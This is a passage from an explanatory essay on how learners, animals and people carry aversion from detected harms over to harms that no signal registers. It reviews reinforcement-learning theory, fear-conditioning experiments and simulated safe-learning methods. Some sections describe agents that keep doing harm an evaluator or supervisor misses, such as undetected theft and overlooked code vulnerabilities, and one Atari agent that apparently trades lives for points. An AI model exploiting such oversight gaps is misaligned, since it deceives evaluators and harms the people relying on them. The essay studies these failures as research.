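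Their remedy is a milder pessimism. They train 500 networks from different random starting points, so the networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar things. They then repeatedly draw ten networks and improve the policy against the five that score it lowest, or against only the lowest. They tested this in a garden with a monitored side, where the robot could see the results of watering both plants and cacti, and an unmonitored side, where it met new kinds of plant. With a single network, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. That plant's code was the exact inverse of a cactus's, which probably made it look especially good to water. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and still watered the familiar plants more than the ordinary policy did.

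This is better than assuming the worst about everything hidden, but it relies on the networks disagreeing. If a harm looked familiar, all 500 could make the same wrong prediction, and the robot would have no reason to be cautious.

### Feedback from a mistaken evaluator

Feedback from people can also hide a harm when the evaluator does give a score, but bases it on what they think happened. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that if the learner knows what the evaluator believed, such approval still shows that people want the ball grasped.

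These results build on *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024), in which an evaluator who sees only part of the agent's behaviour assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened. The evaluator's score is the probability-weighted average of the values of these possibilities. Even a learner given the probabilities can't always recover the values from the scores. If the evaluator always considers a careful job and a botched one equally likely, raising the value of one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves every score the same. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all such score-preserving changes that some reward function could produce.

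Lang and Forré replace the probabilities with a list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. A person attaches a weight to each feature, and two sums use the same weights:

score given = sum of (how strongly the person believes each feature is present × its weight)

true value = sum of (how strongly each feature is really present × its weight)

Suppose validity has a weight of 2 and a vulnerability has a weight of −5. An evaluator who misses the vulnerability in a valid block of code gives the block a score of 2. If the evaluator misses every vulnerability, the vulnerability weight never affects a score. Weights of −5, 0 and +5 then fit the feedback equally well, so the learner might learn to treat vulnerabilities as desirable.

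A second valid block also has a vulnerability, but the evaluator notices this one and gives the block −3. The learner knows what the evaluator saw in each block, so it attributes the difference of 5 to the vulnerability and can work out that the first block is really worth −3 too. Without that knowledge, it would have contradictory scores for two blocks with the same real features, and averaging them would give −0.5.

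Lang and Forré prove a general version. The true values stay ambiguous only to the extent that changing the weights can alter them while leaving all the scores unchanged. This ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs about the cases they saw. The evaluator may make mistakes, even frequent ones, as long as their beliefs vary enough to reveal every weight.

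This result comes closest of these to generalising from X to Y by meaning. The noticed vulnerability is X, the missed one is Y, and the learner transfers the penalty because both contain the same feature with the same weight. But the learner must already know which features matter, what the evaluator believes in each case, and which blocks actually contain a vulnerability. The last requirement may be the hardest, since the learner must recognise a flaw that the evaluator overlooked.

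Knowing someone's beliefs exactly is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré also prove that a more flexible model is enough. It must be able to represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can, and it must leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from large pretrained networks, but present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

### Penalties that are never reconsidered

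Another way to stop avoidance from fading is to prevent the agent from unlearning it. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies an algorithm called A-learning that does this. The agent sees each situation as a set of features and starts with a list of all possible feature-action pairs. When an action brings an aversive signal, the agent permanently deletes the pairs that link that action to the features present at the time. It does the same when an action leads to a situation where no permitted actions remain, so deletions can spread back from a danger to the actions that lead to it.

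Ameloot compares this with an ordinary value learner that chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one. The risky action gives a reward of 5 on each of its first 800 uses, then −10 on each of the next 800, and so on. With a constant learning rate, the learner's estimate keeps rising and falling with recent rewards. A-learning never tries the risky action again after the first aversive signal.

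Ameloot calls a set of pairs a "strategy" if following it can never bring an aversive signal or leave the agent without a permitted action. The theorem has two parts. First, if a strategy exists for a starting point, A-learning never deletes any of it. Second, the list eventually stops changing, because it is finite and can only shrink. After that, every run from a starting point that still has permitted actions avoids aversive signals. The agent generally can't tell when the list has stopped changing.

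Permanence helps with harms that the signal detects only sometimes. If a supervisor notices one theft in ten and the agent can't predict which, it will steal about ten times on average before the first penalty, and then never again. With the payoffs used earlier, an ordinary learner would keep stealing because theft would still increase its total reward on average.

The guarantee covers signals, though, not harms, so an agent that continually does undetectable harm still satisfies the theorem. Ameloot remarks that the theorem holds even if some aversive signals are left out. Fewer signals are easier for the agent to avoid, and some pairs may stay on the list that fuller exploration would have removed.

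The deletions also do not spread to Y. Suppose an animal enters a shed, sees a spider and gets a penalty. It deletes the pairs that link "enter" with "spider" and with "in view". When the spider is hidden, the features are "spider" and "out of view". In A-learning any single feature can permit an action, and "out of view" still permits entering, so the animal goes in. If every feature had to permit the action, the deleted "spider" pair would keep the animal out permanently, but it would also keep it out of a shed with a drawing of a spider on the wall. Ameloot rejects that rule because one unreliable feature could then block every action.

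Because deletions are permanent, the agent can't recover from a false alarm. One faulty signal removes an action in every situation that depends on the deleted pairs, however useful the action is. If every course of action in a task carries some small risk, no strategy exists, and the agent may delete actions until it can do nothing.

### Where the missing information could come from

None of these learners gets the right answer about Y from the rewards alone. Each also relies on information or an assumption that the designer supplies:

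| Result | What the learner has besides the rewards or scores | What it does about a harm that no reward or score ever registers |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Reports on each state from other states, mostly true | Learns it from the reports |
| Parisi and colleagues | A marker for missing rewards, and the assumption that monitoring doesn't change the true reward | The theorem doesn't apply |
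| Kazemipour and colleagues | The same, plus the lowest possible reward | Avoids it, along with hidden goods |
| Lang and Forré | The real features, and a model of what the evaluator believes | Infers it if the scores reveal the weights of its features |
| Ameloot | A rule that penalties are final | Allows it, unless earlier penalties happen to rule it out |

Byrnes's predictor would need both to know when the absence of feedback is uninformative, like the learner of Parisi and colleagues, and to assume that a feature is as bad in Y as it was in X, like the learner of Lang and Forré. The theorems about these learners take as given what an animal or a trained network would have to learn, and neither theorem covers an agent whose features change as it learns.

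The assumption about features can fail, as it did with the cacti. The safest correction is to make some cases of Y detectable, for instance by putting a camera in the hall for a day. Parisi and colleagues' theorem requires only that each reward be visible sometimes, although Kazemipour and colleagues' bound shows how much learning may slow when those occasions are rare. This correction works for a hidden spider or a concealed theft, but it can't work for the planet of distant aliens, where the agent has only others' reports and the assumption that suffering is as bad there as it is nearby.

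## Experiments on fear and avoidance in animals and people

The theorems assume much that an animal has to learn, such as which features matter and when the absence of a signal means safety. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for about a century, mostly with a procedure called fear conditioning. An experimenter shows a neutral cue, such as a blue square, and follows it with a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, the square alone makes people sweat slightly, which electrodes detect as a rise in skin conductance, and people say they expect a shock. If the experimenter then keeps showing the square without the shock, both responses decline, which is called extinction.

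The cue followed by shocks corresponds to X, and a similar cue that is never followed by one corresponds to Y. The match is imperfect because Y is harmless in the laboratory, so a person who stops fearing it is correct. People also notice every shock, whereas a hidden spider stays dangerous without giving any sign. The experiments can therefore show whether fear spreads to Y and how it fades, but only for a kind of harm that people can tell is absent.

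### Fear that spreads by meaning

The sight of a spider and the news that one is behind you have no visual features in common. If fear spread only between things that look or sound alike, a predictor trained on the sight would not respond to the news. Laboratory studies of generalisation typically vary appearance, for instance by changing the colour or size of a shape. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a review of why laboratory results transfer poorly to the clinic, suggests that similarity in appearance accounts for only a small part of how clinical fears spread. For example, someone who gets stuck in a lift may come to fear aeroplanes and crowds, which don't look like lifts.

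In 2012, Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues tested whether fear spreads between things related by meaning. They showed people pictures of animals and tools, never the same picture twice, and gave shocks with many of the pictures from one category. People came to react more strongly to new pictures from that category. *Words putting pain in motion* describes how, in the same way, other tools produce fear by themselves after some tools have come with pain. *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* (2024) cites several later experiments in which fear spread to things related only by concept.

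Tools look somewhat alike, so some researchers build categories from scratch. In a matching task, participants see a figure, pick its partner from a set, and learn from feedback whether they were correct. Over many rounds, they learn to group figures that look nothing alike. In *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014) used this task to create two categories of four abstract figures each. They then paired one member of the first category with a shock and showed one member of the second without a shock. Fear spread to the other three members of the first category, as measured by skin conductance and by how strongly people expected a shock.

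Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy reported in 2014 that fear of typical members of a category spreads to unusual members more readily than the reverse. If so, an animal that had met only one very odd spider would come to fear spiders in general less than one that had met an ordinary spider. Which harms the ground truth detects can therefore affect how readily fear spreads to the harms it misses.

These results support one requirement of Byrnes's mechanism, that X and Y share learned features through which a response can spread. They don't show which part of the brain makes the connection. A participant could have reasoned that tools bring shocks, and that reasoning could have caused the sweating. This explanation is harder to rule out for the made-up categories, because participants had just been explicitly trained on which items belonged together.

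### When the similar cue goes unpunished

When Vervoort and colleagues repeatedly showed the shocked figure without a shock, fear of the other members declined too, but fear of the shocked figure did not decline when they did the same with a member that had never been paired with a shock.

The three-weight learner produces part of this asymmetry. Training on X leaves V(X) at −1 and V(Y) at −0.5. Complete extinction of X raises both of its weights from −0.5 to 0, which also brings V(Y) to 0. Complete extinction of Y raises the shared weight only to −0.25, because the other half of the correction goes to the weight specific to Y. V(X) is then −0.75, a reduction of a quarter, whereas the experiment found no reduction.

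A loss that small might go undetected in skin conductance, which varies a great deal from trial to trial. Or people may treat the harmless figure as an exception, without changing their opinion of the rest. If they do, similar but harmless things such as toy spiders and drawings reduce the fear of hidden spiders less than shared weights imply, which would make an upstream predictor's task easier.

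How well people learn to separate X from a similar Y is easier to measure, because most conditioning experiments include a control cue that never brings a shock. Lyons, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*, used the letters J, H and F as cues with 28 students. J and H ended in a shock half the time and F never did. After training, the students' estimates of how often a shock came differed between the shocked letters and F by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. Their reported fear differed by 1.7 to 1.8, but their skin conductance by only 0.5 to 0.6. People evidently learn within one session which letters are safe. Their physical responses to the letters differ less than their stated beliefs do, though some of that gap is probably measurement noise.

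This result fits the prediction that an unpunished Y ends up with little aversion attached to it. But F may never have frightened anyone, so the result doesn't clearly demonstrate fading.

Fear that has faded can also come back. *Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*, by Hermans, Craske and colleagues, reviews experiments on two ways this happens. In renewal, the fear returns when the person meets the cue outside the setting where extinction took place. In reinstatement, an unannounced shock brings it back. *Worrying Affects Associative Fear Learning* reports an example of reinstatement. A single reminder shock after extinction raised people's expectation of further shocks, both for the cue that had once been followed by shocks and for the cue that never had. The expectation declined again over further trials without shocks.

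Psychologists usually conclude that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds new learning that competes with it. A learner with shared weights would behave similarly. Suppose a cue has a value of −1 and an experimenter extinguishes it in a new room. The correction divides equally between the cue and the room, so the cue ends at −0.5 and the room at +0.5. In a third room, which has no weight yet, the cue is still worth −0.5, so half the fear returns.

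Renewal of this kind slows the fading that Byrnes describes but doesn't prevent it. If the experimenter extinguishes the cue again in the third room, its weight halves to −0.25, and it halves again in each new room. A person who met hidden spiders only in the cellar might still fear them in the attic, but someone who met them everywhere would eventually have no new place where the fear could return.

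Conscious knowledge may explain some of the fear that returns after extinction. Oyarzún, Càmara and colleagues (2018) found in *Implicit but not explicit extinction to threat-conditioned stimulus prevents spontaneous recovery* that implicit extinction prevented a heightened startle response from returning over time, while explicit extinction did not. Perhaps people who can see what the experimenter is doing learn a rule about the experiment ("the shocks are off now"), and their older response stays largely unchanged.

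### Avoidance that keeps itself going

Most extinction experiments make people or animals face the cue. Outside the laboratory they can often leave, and then they don't learn that the danger has gone.

In the best-known demonstration, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) put dogs in a box divided in two by a barrier. A signal came on, and a few seconds later a strong shock passed through the floor unless the dog had jumped to the other side. The dogs soon jumped at every signal. The experimenters then switched the shocks off, and many of the dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials.

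Early psychologists regarded avoidance as an ordinary reflex. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the theories, describes Vladimir Bekhterev's experiments, in which a dog learned to lift its leg at a signal that came before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas an avoidance response cancels the shock. An animal that avoids successfully therefore has the same experience as one in no danger.

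O. H. Mowrer proposed his two-factor theory to explain why the response continues. The animal first learns to fear the signal because it is paired with the shock. Jumping then relieves the fear, and this relief acts as a reward. Solomon's dogs were hard to explain with this theory because they kept jumping after the shocks stopped. Without shocks, the signal should have stopped frightening them, and jumping should no longer have brought relief.

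*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* gives a more detailed account using temporal-difference learning. It models an animal that waits beside a barrier after a light comes on, through a series of moments that ends in a shock. The earlier moments acquire bad values from the later ones, as the shed door did from the spider. Jumping carries a small penalty, but it takes the animal from a moment with a value of, say, −0.9 to a place with a value of 0, which the learner registers as an improvement.

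The article compares the model with rodents that received shocks about ten seconds after a light and at first could not escape. The experimenters then opened an exit and turned off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals left faster and faster, although there were no longer any shocks to avoid. The habit lasted for many trials but eventually faded, and after 270 trials the animals stayed past the time when the shock used to come.

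The learning rule can explain the delay. An animal that jumps early corrects its estimates only for the early moments. The moments just before the time when the shock used to come keep their bad values until the animal starts to linger long enough to experience them.

In people, avoidance can leave the fear itself intact. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) first paired cues with shocks and taught people to cancel the shock by pressing a button. They then presented one of the cues repeatedly without shocks, a procedure called extinction, and only one group could still press the button. Finally, they presented the cue to both groups without the button. The group that had gone through extinction without the button showed the usual loss of fear. The other group still expected shocks and had strong skin conductance responses. Lovibond and colleagues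 call this "protection from extinction".

The simple rule for updating weights explains this without any special mechanism. Suppose the cue has a weight of −1 and pressing the button has a weight of +1. Together they predict 0, no shock comes, and the error is 0, so neither weight changes however many times the person presses. Without the button, the cue still predicts −1. The effect doesn't require a response. Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty, in *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, ran two experiments in which a second cue that reliably meant "no shock" accompanied the frightening one during extinction. When the frightening cue later appeared alone, the fear returned.

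In the three-weight learner, "out of view" becomes a safety signal of this kind. It protects the bad value of the concept "spider" but doesn't help with Y, where the two weights cancel.

Animals differ in how long they keep avoiding after the shocks stop, and the recent evidence on why is mixed. Wistar-Kyoto rats avoid so reliably that they can't discover when the shocks have stopped, but *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* reports that this doesn't fully explain their persistence. The rats respond less by the end of an extinction session, then avoid again on the first trial of the next one. Housing them in pairs to reduce anxiety speeds up extinction within a session but doesn't eliminate that first response.

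Several laboratories use a task in which a rat can press a bar for food or step onto a safe platform when a tone warns of a shock. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), some rats trained for 8 days and others for 20. The experimenters then blocked the platform with a transparent barrier and played the tone without shocks for four days. The rats with longer training still froze more on the fourth day and kept avoiding afterwards. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) found no such impairment in three experiments, but its avoidance training lasted only two days, which may explain the difference. Few of its rats were persistent avoiders, compared with about a quarter of the animals in other platform studies.

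A rat that keeps avoiding might not have learned that the tone is harmless, or it might have learned this and kept avoiding anyway. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* describes a version of the experiment meant to separate these possibilities. The platform was absent during extinction and came back only once the tone barely interrupted a rat's bar pressing, which took three to five days. Avoidance that persists after this procedure is hard to attribute to remaining fear of the tone.

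Avoidance is probably much more likely to persist when it has little downside. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* had people cancel a shock by clicking a button, which had no downside for them. They kept clicking after an extinction phase in which the shocks stopped and the button was unavailable. The article compares this to carrying anxiety pills, a precaution so easy that nobody has a reason to drop it. Avoidance may also be rewarding in itself. In the first experiment of *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (2024), 72 people learned that a coloured square appeared whenever they successfully avoided an unpleasant outcome. In a later phase with new patterns and no unpleasant outcomes, they avoided more in response to the pattern for which avoiding produced the square than to the one for which it produced nothing.

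These results limit the fading argument, which assumes that the agent meets Y. Real animals may avoid a thing for hundreds of trials without finding out whether it is still harmful. But in nearly all of these experiments, the animal is avoiding a cue that once came with shocks. This is avoidance of X, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of generalisation. Avoidance based only on resemblance starts out weaker, and a smaller gain is enough to overcome it. The limit matters most for precautions that require the agent to give up little, and least for undetected theft, where the agent gives up something every time it abstains.

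### Fear from words and thoughts

Byrnes's predictor should respond to the belief that a spider is present, even without any sensory sign of one. Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2001) came close to testing this by telling people that a shock might come whenever a square of a certain colour appeared. No shock came, but the square raised people's skin conductance and increased activity in the left amygdala, a brain structure that responds to threats. *Words as cultivators of others minds*, an article on how language shapes thinking, treats such "instructed fear conditioning" as evidence that people can learn fears through words alone.

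Many experiments on anticipation do not isolate it from direct experience of the harm. In *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency*, participants received a few painful shocks early on and then worked through blocks with the word "threat" or "safe" on the screen. Fear in the threat blocks could come from the word, the earlier shocks, or both.

Instructed fear may have a simple explanation, because Phelps's participants believed that a real shock was likely, and any learner that estimates future reward should give a likely shock a bad value. Fear that persists when a person expects nothing to happen is more informative about the upstream account, and Lyons and colleagues found such fear. After the training with letters, they asked participants to imagine one of the two shocked letters and the safe letter F, with no shocks. Imagining the shocked letter produced more reported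 fear and a larger skin conductance response, each by about half a standard deviation, even though participants put the chance of a shock close to zero for both letters. They gave these estimates at the end of the phase, so they may have been less sure at the beginning.

The strength of such reactions seems to depend on how vividly a person imagines. People with aphantasia can't voluntarily form mental pictures, but they can think about the same things in words or facts. *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Monzel, Agren and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with aphantasia had weaker bodily reactions than others when they read frightening stories, but reacted normally to frightening pictures. A predictor that reads the world model would behave this way if the relevant features were less active in a person without imagery.

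### Whether imagination changes the fear

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the gate stops the predictor from learning while a person is imagining something. Therapists who use imaginal exposure assume roughly the opposite, since they ask patients to imagine what they fear repeatedly and expect the fear to decline.

In *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination* (2018), Reddan, Wager and Schiller tested whether imagining a feared sound could reduce fear of it. According to Health Imaging, a trade news site, 68 people first learned to associate a sound with an uncomfortable shock. One group then heard the sound repeatedly, a second imagined hearing it, and a third imagined birdsong and rain. None of them received further shocks. Afterwards, the first two groups no longer feared the sound, but the third still did. Reddan said in a University of Colorado Boulder release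 that real and imagined exposure had statistically indistinguishable effects across the whole brain.

The third group's results show that people had to think about the sound itself to lose the fear. Neither the passage of time nor pleasant daydreaming was enough. Mount Sinai, the other institution involved, also reports that imagined extinction worked better in people whose auditory cortex was more active, as one would expect if they were in effect playing the sound to themselves.

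Monzel and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered experiment. They compared 30 people with aphantasia, 30 ordinary controls who imagined with their eyes closed, and 30 others who stared at a bright screen, which disrupts visual imagery. The cue was a picture of a Christmas bauble or a banana box. Fear declined in all three groups during imagined exposure, so thinking of the object without picturing it was enough. Fear returned in every group after reminder shocks. Because every group thought about the cue, the experiment doesn't show how much fear would have declined if people had thought about something else.

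The most recent study provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. Lyons and colleagues trained people to fear two letters and had them imagine only one, so each person served as their own comparison. When both letters appeared on the screen again, people reported the same fear of each. Skin conductance didn't differ reliably between the two letters either, and that direct comparison is the relevant test. Only the letter they hadn't imagined still produced a significantly larger response than the safe letter. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that other studies associate with extinction, was higher for the imagined letter (p = 0.044). During the imagery phase, responses didn't decline detectably from the early trials to the late ones.

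*Worrying Affects Associative Fear Learning*, by contrast, reports that people who had worried during the experiment showed a stronger return of shock expectancy after a reminder shock than people who hadn't. The result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the effect is real, thinking about a danger can preserve or strengthen a fear as well as reduce it.

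Taken at face value, Reddan and colleagues' results contradict the claim that the predictor doesn't learn during imagination. A small leak in the gate wouldn't explain them. Imagined exposure worked about as well as real exposure, but a predictor that learned a hundredth as fast in imagination would have barely changed by the end of the session.

Byrnes could answer in three ways. One is that the predictor stayed the same and something else changed, such as the person's belief about the sound. This is less plausible as a complete answer because the participants in Lyons and colleagues' study already believed that no shock was coming and were afraid anyway.

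He could also point out that shocks differ from hidden spiders because the participants, who had electrodes on their skin, could feel that no shock came. When people can feel a harm, its absence is informative even while their eyes are closed, so a well-designed gate should stay open. This defends the general idea of gated updating, but not the particular rule in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which opens or closes the gate depending on whether the person is attending to what they see.

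The last answer comes from his earlier account of the boy on the ladder. Repeated imagining might wear down a fear, as standing on the ladder did. That would also explain why deliberate repetition weakens a fear but brief, scattered thoughts don't. But then someone who thought about a hidden spider for long enough would stop minding it too.

The content of the thought probably matters too. Tor Wager, a senior author of the paper, recommends imagining the threat "but without the negative consequences". People who worry usually imagine the consequences as well. If an imagined shock provokes some of the same bodily reaction as a real one, that reaction may serve as the predictor's correct answer and train it to keep firing. The worriers and the people who imagined a harmless sound would then both be learning from outcomes they supplied themselves. This requires the gate to be at least partly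 open during thought.

### Innate detectors of threat

Byrnes's account of spiders starts with a detector that works before any learning. The clearest evidence for such detectors comes from mice. Yilmaz and Meister (2013) projected an expanding dark disc, like the shadow of a diving bird, onto a screen above laboratory mice. The mice ran for shelter or froze without any training. Discs that didn't resemble an approaching object had much less effect.

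In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist but less confident about where they are. He isn't certain that the visual ones are in the superior colliculus itself, because a neighbouring area, the parabigeminal nucleus, might do some or all of the detecting. He also warns against accepting the published papers uncritically, because he distrusts some of their methods.

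Even an innate reaction can fade. Mice that repeatedly see the expanding shadow without being attacked learn to stop fleeing. The innate detector might still respond to the shadow while the animal suppresses the urge to flee, or the detector's response might have weakened. Byrnes's theory requires the first explanation, because the predictor stays accurate by learning from the detector's signal.

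The evidence on spiders and snakes comes mainly from babies, who have had little chance to learn about either. Hoehl and colleagues (2017) showed six-month-olds pictures of spiders and flowers, or of snakes and fish. The babies' pupils widened more at the spiders and snakes, which suggests greater arousal.

Critics of such findings point out that arousal needn't be fear. Pupils also widen when something is interesting, and babies don't generally cry or pull away at the sight of a snake. An innate tendency to pay attention to snakes would make it easy for a baby to learn to fear them from a frightened parent, but it wouldn't be a penalty by itself. The pictures also didn't move, whereas the detector Byrnes describes responds partly to movement.

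Experiments on adults are weaker evidence about what is innate. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* covers seven studies that measured people's brain activity while showing them pictures of things they feared, too briefly for them to notice. People with a phobia have usually had years to learn it, so a fast response in an adult could come from a learned predictor as easily as from an innate detector.

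*As soon as there was life, there was danger*, an essay on the evolution of survival behaviour, describes experiments that raise a different difficulty. Threats that people didn't consciously see activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses, but healthy participants reported no emotional feeling, even when researchers pressed them. A racing heart or sweating hands may therefore occur without any unpleasant feeling. The upstream account requires the reaction to enter the reward, and we can't tell from skin conductance whether it does.

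The location of the predictor is also unsettled. Byrnes places his short-term predictors mostly in small groups of cells in or near the amygdala and in part of the nucleus accumbens. *Words as cultivators of others minds* supports him by noting that people with damage to the amygdala don't acquire the usual bodily response to a cue paired with a shock. Brain scans of healthy people are less clear. Lyons and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found no consistent amygdala activity during conditioning or extinction, and a pooled analysis of 2,199 people that found such activity only in the early trials. Reddan and colleagues report that activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted how well extinction worked, but only in the group that imagined the sound. That would fit a predictor roughly where Byrnes suggests, though it would be learning at a time when he says it shouldn't.

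### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

None of these experiments separates upstream from downstream generalisation. If someone sweats at Y or pays to avoid it, the cause could be either a real penalty that Y brings or a learned value that hasn't faded yet. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a harm that people can know about without sensing it, and a result that the two explanations predict differently.

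An experiment could recruit people who are moderately afraid of spiders and show them a large one moving behind glass. An assistant then puts the spider in a closed wooden box behind the participant's chair. The box never opens, so sitting near it never leads to a sighting or a bite. Skin conductance measures the bodily reaction, and the smallest payment people will accept to sit there again measures how bad they consider the experience.

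Payment also provides the test. Suppose the hidden spider starts with a value of −0.5, each of the first ten sittings pays 0.5, and the next ten pay nothing. If every sitting moves the value a fifth of the way towards the reward, four kinds of learner end up in different places:

| Learner | Value after ten paid sittings | Value after ten more unpaid sittings |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream generalisation only | 0.39 | 0.04 |
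| Value function that stops learning near the spider | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Upstream predictor that keeps learning | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Upstream predictor with a closed gate | −0.05 | −0.45 |

Only with a closed gate and an upstream predictor does the aversion nearly disappear and then grow back while nothing bad happens.

The aversion could also return for other reasons. People might resent losing the payment, so the researcher should offer the same payments for a second box that they know is empty, and compare the two. Fear also recovers with time, so another group should spend the unpaid period away from the box. If the aversion returns only in people who keep sitting near the spider, recovery with time can't explain it.

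Another group could test the rule for closing the gate by looking at a glass tank with the spider hidden under a piece of bark. They would know the spider is there, but their innate detector would not respond. If the predictor learns whenever people attend to what they see, this group's fear should fade, unless looking at the tank stops them thinking about the spider. People with their backs to the wooden box should stay afraid.

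With animals, a researcher could look for the penalty more directly by recording the dopamine signals that many neuroscientists interpret as the error r − V. If V(Y) is −0.5 and an encounter with Y ends harmlessly, a purely downstream learner has an error of +0.5. Over repeated encounters, these errors remove the aversion. A learner with a gated upstream predictor receives −0.5, which matches V(Y), so its error is 0. The recording would have to start early, because after a few dozen encounters the downstream learner's error would also be close to 0.

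## Experiments with simulated learners

The programmer decides what enters a simulated learner's reward, so, unlike with an animal or a person, there is no doubt about whether fear does. Researchers have added separate danger predictors to such learners since at least 2016. Most of them were working on forgetting, a different problem from the hidden spider. A learner that avoids disasters stops seeing them, and it may then forget what it was avoiding and do it again.

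### Forgetting caused by success

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), then a standard program for learning video games. A DQN uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action in each situation. It trains the network on samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience in which new records replace the oldest. An agent that avoids disasters for long enough therefore loses its last record of one, and later updates fit the network only to safe situations. Because the same weights produce every estimate, the estimates for dangerous situations drift until one is high enough to attract the agent. A larger penalty doesn't help, since it disappears along with the record. Keeping every record only slows the forgetting, because disasters become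 an ever smaller share of the samples.

A parking simulation in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a learner can forget as old records leave its replay buffer, though here it forgot a skill rather than a danger. The agents practised four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One learner with a replay buffer kept its skill at the first kind throughout the second. Then the buffer filled up, the oldest records began to disappear, and from about step 1.25 million the learner got worse at the first kind.

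Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show how easily a learner can lose a safe policy. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 plus some noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. If the player goes past either edge, it falls off and the game ends. The solution is to move left above some position and right below it. A DQN finds a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapses into always moving right, and the player falls. In the safe positions that fill the DQN's replay buffer, moving right brings more reward, and a network trained only on those positions has no data showing that the player can fall.

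The remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a situation s will lead to disaster within a set number of steps, the fear radius. Whenever the agent has a disaster, the program stores the situations just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. After every step, it trains the fear model on a sample drawn half from each buffer. Disasters are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep the situations that led to every one, so the fear model doesn't forget them.

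An ordinary DQN moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next situation, s′. Intrinsic fear changes the target to

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The published formula leaves out γ, which the paper includes when it first defines the ordinary target.) If the next situation is itself the disaster, the target is r − λ. Subtracting λF(s′) from the target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward, so the fear model is upstream in Byrnes's sense.

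On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also did far better than a plain DQN at balancing a pole on a moving cart, but only with a long enough fear radius. In the unsuccessful attempts, the fear model flagged exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole.

In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and died less than the plain DQN. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the fearful agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored higher but died about as often, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points, since enough reward can outweigh a penalty of fixed size.

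They also prove that the fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. Adventure Seeker needed a λ of 40, so the same ε allows a loss of 0.4, and the guarantee is weak there unless the best policy almost never goes near the edge.

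This forgetting and the unlearning that Byrnes describes look alike in behavior, since the agent stops avoiding something it used to avoid, but they have different causes. The forgetful agent has too little experience of the danger, and its next disaster will correct it. An animal that keeps meeting hidden spiders has plenty of experience, all of it reassuring, and each new encounter weakens its aversion further. Old records help against forgetting but not against unlearning, because the old records of Y show a reward of zero.

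For the same reason, intrinsic fear probably wouldn't keep an animal afraid of hidden spiders. The method stores past disasters but has no gate, so each uneventful visit would go into the safe buffer with the label 0, and the fear model would learn to tell hidden spiders from visible ones.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without a single disaster. A person watched the agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. Once the Blocker did well on examples it hadn't been trained on, it permanently replaced the person and received no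 further updates.

The experiments used three catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The Pong catastrophe comes closest to a harm the reward function cannot detect, because the ordinary game doesn't penalise it. After the person left, only the Blocker could detect it.

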